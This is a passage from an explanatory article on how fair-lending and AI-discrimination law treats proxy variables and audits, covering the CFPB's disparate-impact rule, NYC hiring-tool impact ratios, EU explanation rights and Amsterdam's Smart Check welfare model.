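The CFPB didn't say whether a lender is intentionally applying a proxy if it audits its model, learns that postcode is a proxy for race and keeps using it. Industry groups had asked the agency to confirm that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove intentional discrimination, but it left that question to the courts. Some lenders may choose not to look for proxies if knowing about one could later be used as evidence of intent.

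Lenders also use the word "proxy" in a different sense, for estimates of applicants' race based on names and addresses. They use these estimates to check their decisions for disparities when they have no record of race. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that this *proxy analysis* remains acceptable. The agency declined because the necessary guidance would be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation and because it has no authority to advise on other laws.

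The rule doesn't forbid proxy analysis, but lenders have some reason to be wary of it. In its explanation of the rule, the CFPB objects that disparate-impact liability compels lenders to examine outcomes by group and perhaps change their policies. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges the rule in court, cites comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce. The complaint argues that lenders will stop voluntary checks for disparities because they fear the CFPB would treat any correction as disparate treatment. That would be a serious loss, since an auditor can't test whether a feature encodes race without some estimate of race.

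### Arguments for and against the rule

The CFPB mainly argues that ECOA, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, has no phrase referring to the effects of an action. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing statutes that do have such phrases, including "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable".

Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide to applying ECOA, and Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. Opponents also note that the Supreme Court interpreted a section of the Fair Housing Act to cover disparate impact even though the section has no wording about effects. The CFPB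 answers that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, and that ECOA has nothing comparable.

Few appeals courts have examined whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two found that it does, with little discussion of the text, and two assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds. The statute's wording gives the CFPB a reasonable case, but the history favors its opponents. Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's interpretation.

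The practical dispute is about how lenders respond to the threat of liability. The CFPB argues that lenders balance outcomes by race and avoid new policies that might expand credit, and that liability increases the burden on developers of AI models. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, the agency offered no example of racial balancing in five decades. Instead, lenders have removed unnecessary barriers for everyone, such as by changing how they treat non-taxable income and criminal records. The Innovation Council, whose members include the lending platform Upstart, told the CFPB that disparate-impact liability promotes a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination".

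The technical evidence supports parts of both arguments. Changing a biased label, as the maker of the health algorithm did, can shrink a racial gap without using anyone's race, so it is not racial balancing. But in the studies of gender and lending, the best remedy was to give the model the applicant's gender. ECOA forbids this even when a lender faces a disparate-impact claim. When accidental proxies no longer make lenders liable under ECOA, they also have less reason to take the legal risk of averaging out a protected attribute.

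Opponents have a stronger objection, which commenters raised with the CFPB, that intent is especially difficult to prove for automated models. Fitting a model involves no motive, and its developers may not know what information it uses. The CFPB replied that ECOA still forbids pretexts and intentional proxies, and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice. This answers the legal objection if the CFPB has read the statute correctly, but the agency is conceding that some harmful proxies will go unchallenged.

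### Lawsuits and state laws

The National Fair Housing Alliance filed its suit in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, with a California nonprofit and two companies that test lending models for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI. The companies say they have already lost work because lenders want fewer of these tests or none at all. Their account is early evidence that the rule is reducing audits, although they have a financial interest in the case. The plaintiffs want the court to vacate the rule, arguing that it violates ECOA and is poorly justified. They also object to the procedure, including a 32-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving. The CFPB considers the period sufficient because it received about 64,500 comments.

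The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as widening the legal battle. Both suits also challenge the rule's other changes, which narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

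Disparate-impact claims remain possible under other laws. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and other loans tied to homes, despite a federal proposal in January 2026 to repeal the regulation on disparate impact in housing. Borrowers must rely on state law for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there.

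Fourteen state attorneys general took the same position in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that federal agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress or change the protections in state law.

Massachusetts has already applied its law to a proxy variable. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general about its underwriting. One claim was that the lender's use of the average default rate at an applicant's college had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. That rate may help predict repayment, but using it also penalizes applicants for other students' defaults. Under the new federal rule, a challenger would have to show that the lender intended the variable as a proxy for race.

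Lenders are fighting the state laws too. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule on September 3, 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the safest way to comply is to base decisions on race, which federal law forbids. It also says the rule lets challengers use national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't require them to show that a gap is large or statistically significant.

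The objection about data is reasonable if the association has described the rule correctly. A difference between a lender's borrowers and the local population may reflect who applied rather than how the model scored them, and small samples can produce gaps by chance. These problems are reasons to measure better, but they don't show that measuring outcomes forces lenders to use race.

### New York City's hiring audits

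New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group:

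impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the overall median. The ratios cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants, with these results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
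|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 100 | 25% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Black men | 150 | 27 | 18% | 0.72 |
| Black women | 150 | 24 | 16% | 0.64 |

Overall, the tool selects 18.7% of women and 23.1% of men, a ratio of 0.81. The combined categories are useful because they show the much lower ratio for Black women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.64 and keep using the tool. Federal employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but only as a rule of thumb.

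An impact ratio doesn't show which features the tool uses. The 0.64 could come from a proxy such as the applicant's college, or from a real difference in relevant experience. A ratio of 1.00 doesn't rule out a proxy either. The bank in the earlier example that sorted applicants by race and then adjusted its approvals would have had a ratio of 1.00. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, although language models penalized disabled candidates in recent résumé tests.

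Combining data from several employers can also hide a disparity. The city allows an employer to use pooled data if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose two employers each have 500 male and 500 female applicants. At one, the tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women. At the other, where the jobs are different, it selects 18% of men and 30% of women. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.60, but in the pooled data the tool selects 24% of each sex and the ratio is 1.00. Both employers could publish the pooled ratio, although applicants would learn more from each employer's own ratio.

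Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Most of the others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not use such tools, and an employer can decide that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" a decision. An outsider can't tell these cases apart. An employer with a poor ratio also has an incentive to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

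The city has done little to check compliance. Its enforcement agency examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies in an audit published in December 2025 and found at least 17 potential cases.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone further, requiring developers of high-risk systems and organizations that use them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as lending, hiring and housing. Organizations using these systems would also have had to assess their impact and give people reasons for adverse decisions. The state postponed the act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The original duties never came into force, so there are no results to judge them by.

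### Explanations under European law

European law gives people broader rights to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant, fully automated decision about them. The EU's Court of Justice clarified what this requires in case C-203/22, decided on February 27, 2025. The case arose after an Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

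The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step is enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must submit it to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

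An explanation of this kind resembles a paired test on a single person. If a lender reports that it would have approved the same applicant at another address, that is direct evidence that the decision relied on the address. This is more informative than a list of factors without their effects. But the lender chooses which changes to report, and it could describe how a higher income would have helped without mentioning the address. The theory of what explanations a regulator should demand also implies that an accurate summary can leave out the feature that matters. The applicant also can't learn from one case whether the address stands in for ethnicity.

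Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask an organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. The right covers most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring and eligibility for public benefits. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

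The National Law Review (July 2026), in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These duties include checking training data for bias and keeping technical records. Without such records, an organization may struggle to give an applicant an explanation that is faithful as well as readable.

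### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build many of these safeguards into a model before using it. The city wanted the model, called Smart Check, to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation for errors or possible fraud. The city shared data and documents with journalists, who examined how the model worked. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun (2025) described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

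The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, their number of past addresses and whether they had received benefits before. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They also chose an additive model, whose curves they could inspect.

Despite these precautions, the model wrongly flagged applicants from non-Western backgrounds more often than others when the city tested it on past cases. The developers could discover this because they had data on applicants' backgrounds for the test, even though the model didn't use that data.

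They responded by *reweighting* the training data, which changes how much each past case counts. In a standard version, the weight for each combination of group and outcome is

weight = (share in the group × share with the outcome) / share with both

Suppose 100 past investigations covered 40 people with a migration background, 20 of whom had made errors, and 60 other people, 15 of whom had made errors. The overall error rate is 35%.

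| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration background, errors | 20 | 0.70 | 14 |
| Migration background, no errors | 20 | 1.30 | 26 |
| Others, errors | 15 | 1.40 | 21 |
| Others, no errors | 45 | 0.87 | 39 |

After reweighting, both groups have an error rate of 35%, so a feature no longer helps the model merely because it correlates with migration background. The model doesn't need data on anyone's background when it scores new applications. However, reweighting removes the difference between the groups whether it is real or caused by biased investigations.

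After reweighting, Amsterdam's model was about equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the test data. But in a 2023 pilot on new applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city found no clear improvement over its caseworkers. The city abandoned the project that November.

The reason for the reversal is uncertain. The people the city had already investigated may have differed from ordinary new applicants, in which case a correction fitted to those investigations could easily be wrong for the pilot. Some of the new disparity could also be due to chance, because a short pilot produces few confirmed errors in each group.

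The city found the problem by running the model on new applications, following up on its predictions and comparing mistakes between groups. Inspecting the features or the curves could not have settled whether the model would treat new applicants fairly. A paired test that changed only gender or nationality would have found nothing, because neither was an input. New York's impact ratios would have been less informative, because they compare how often a tool selects people from each group, not whether the selections were correct.
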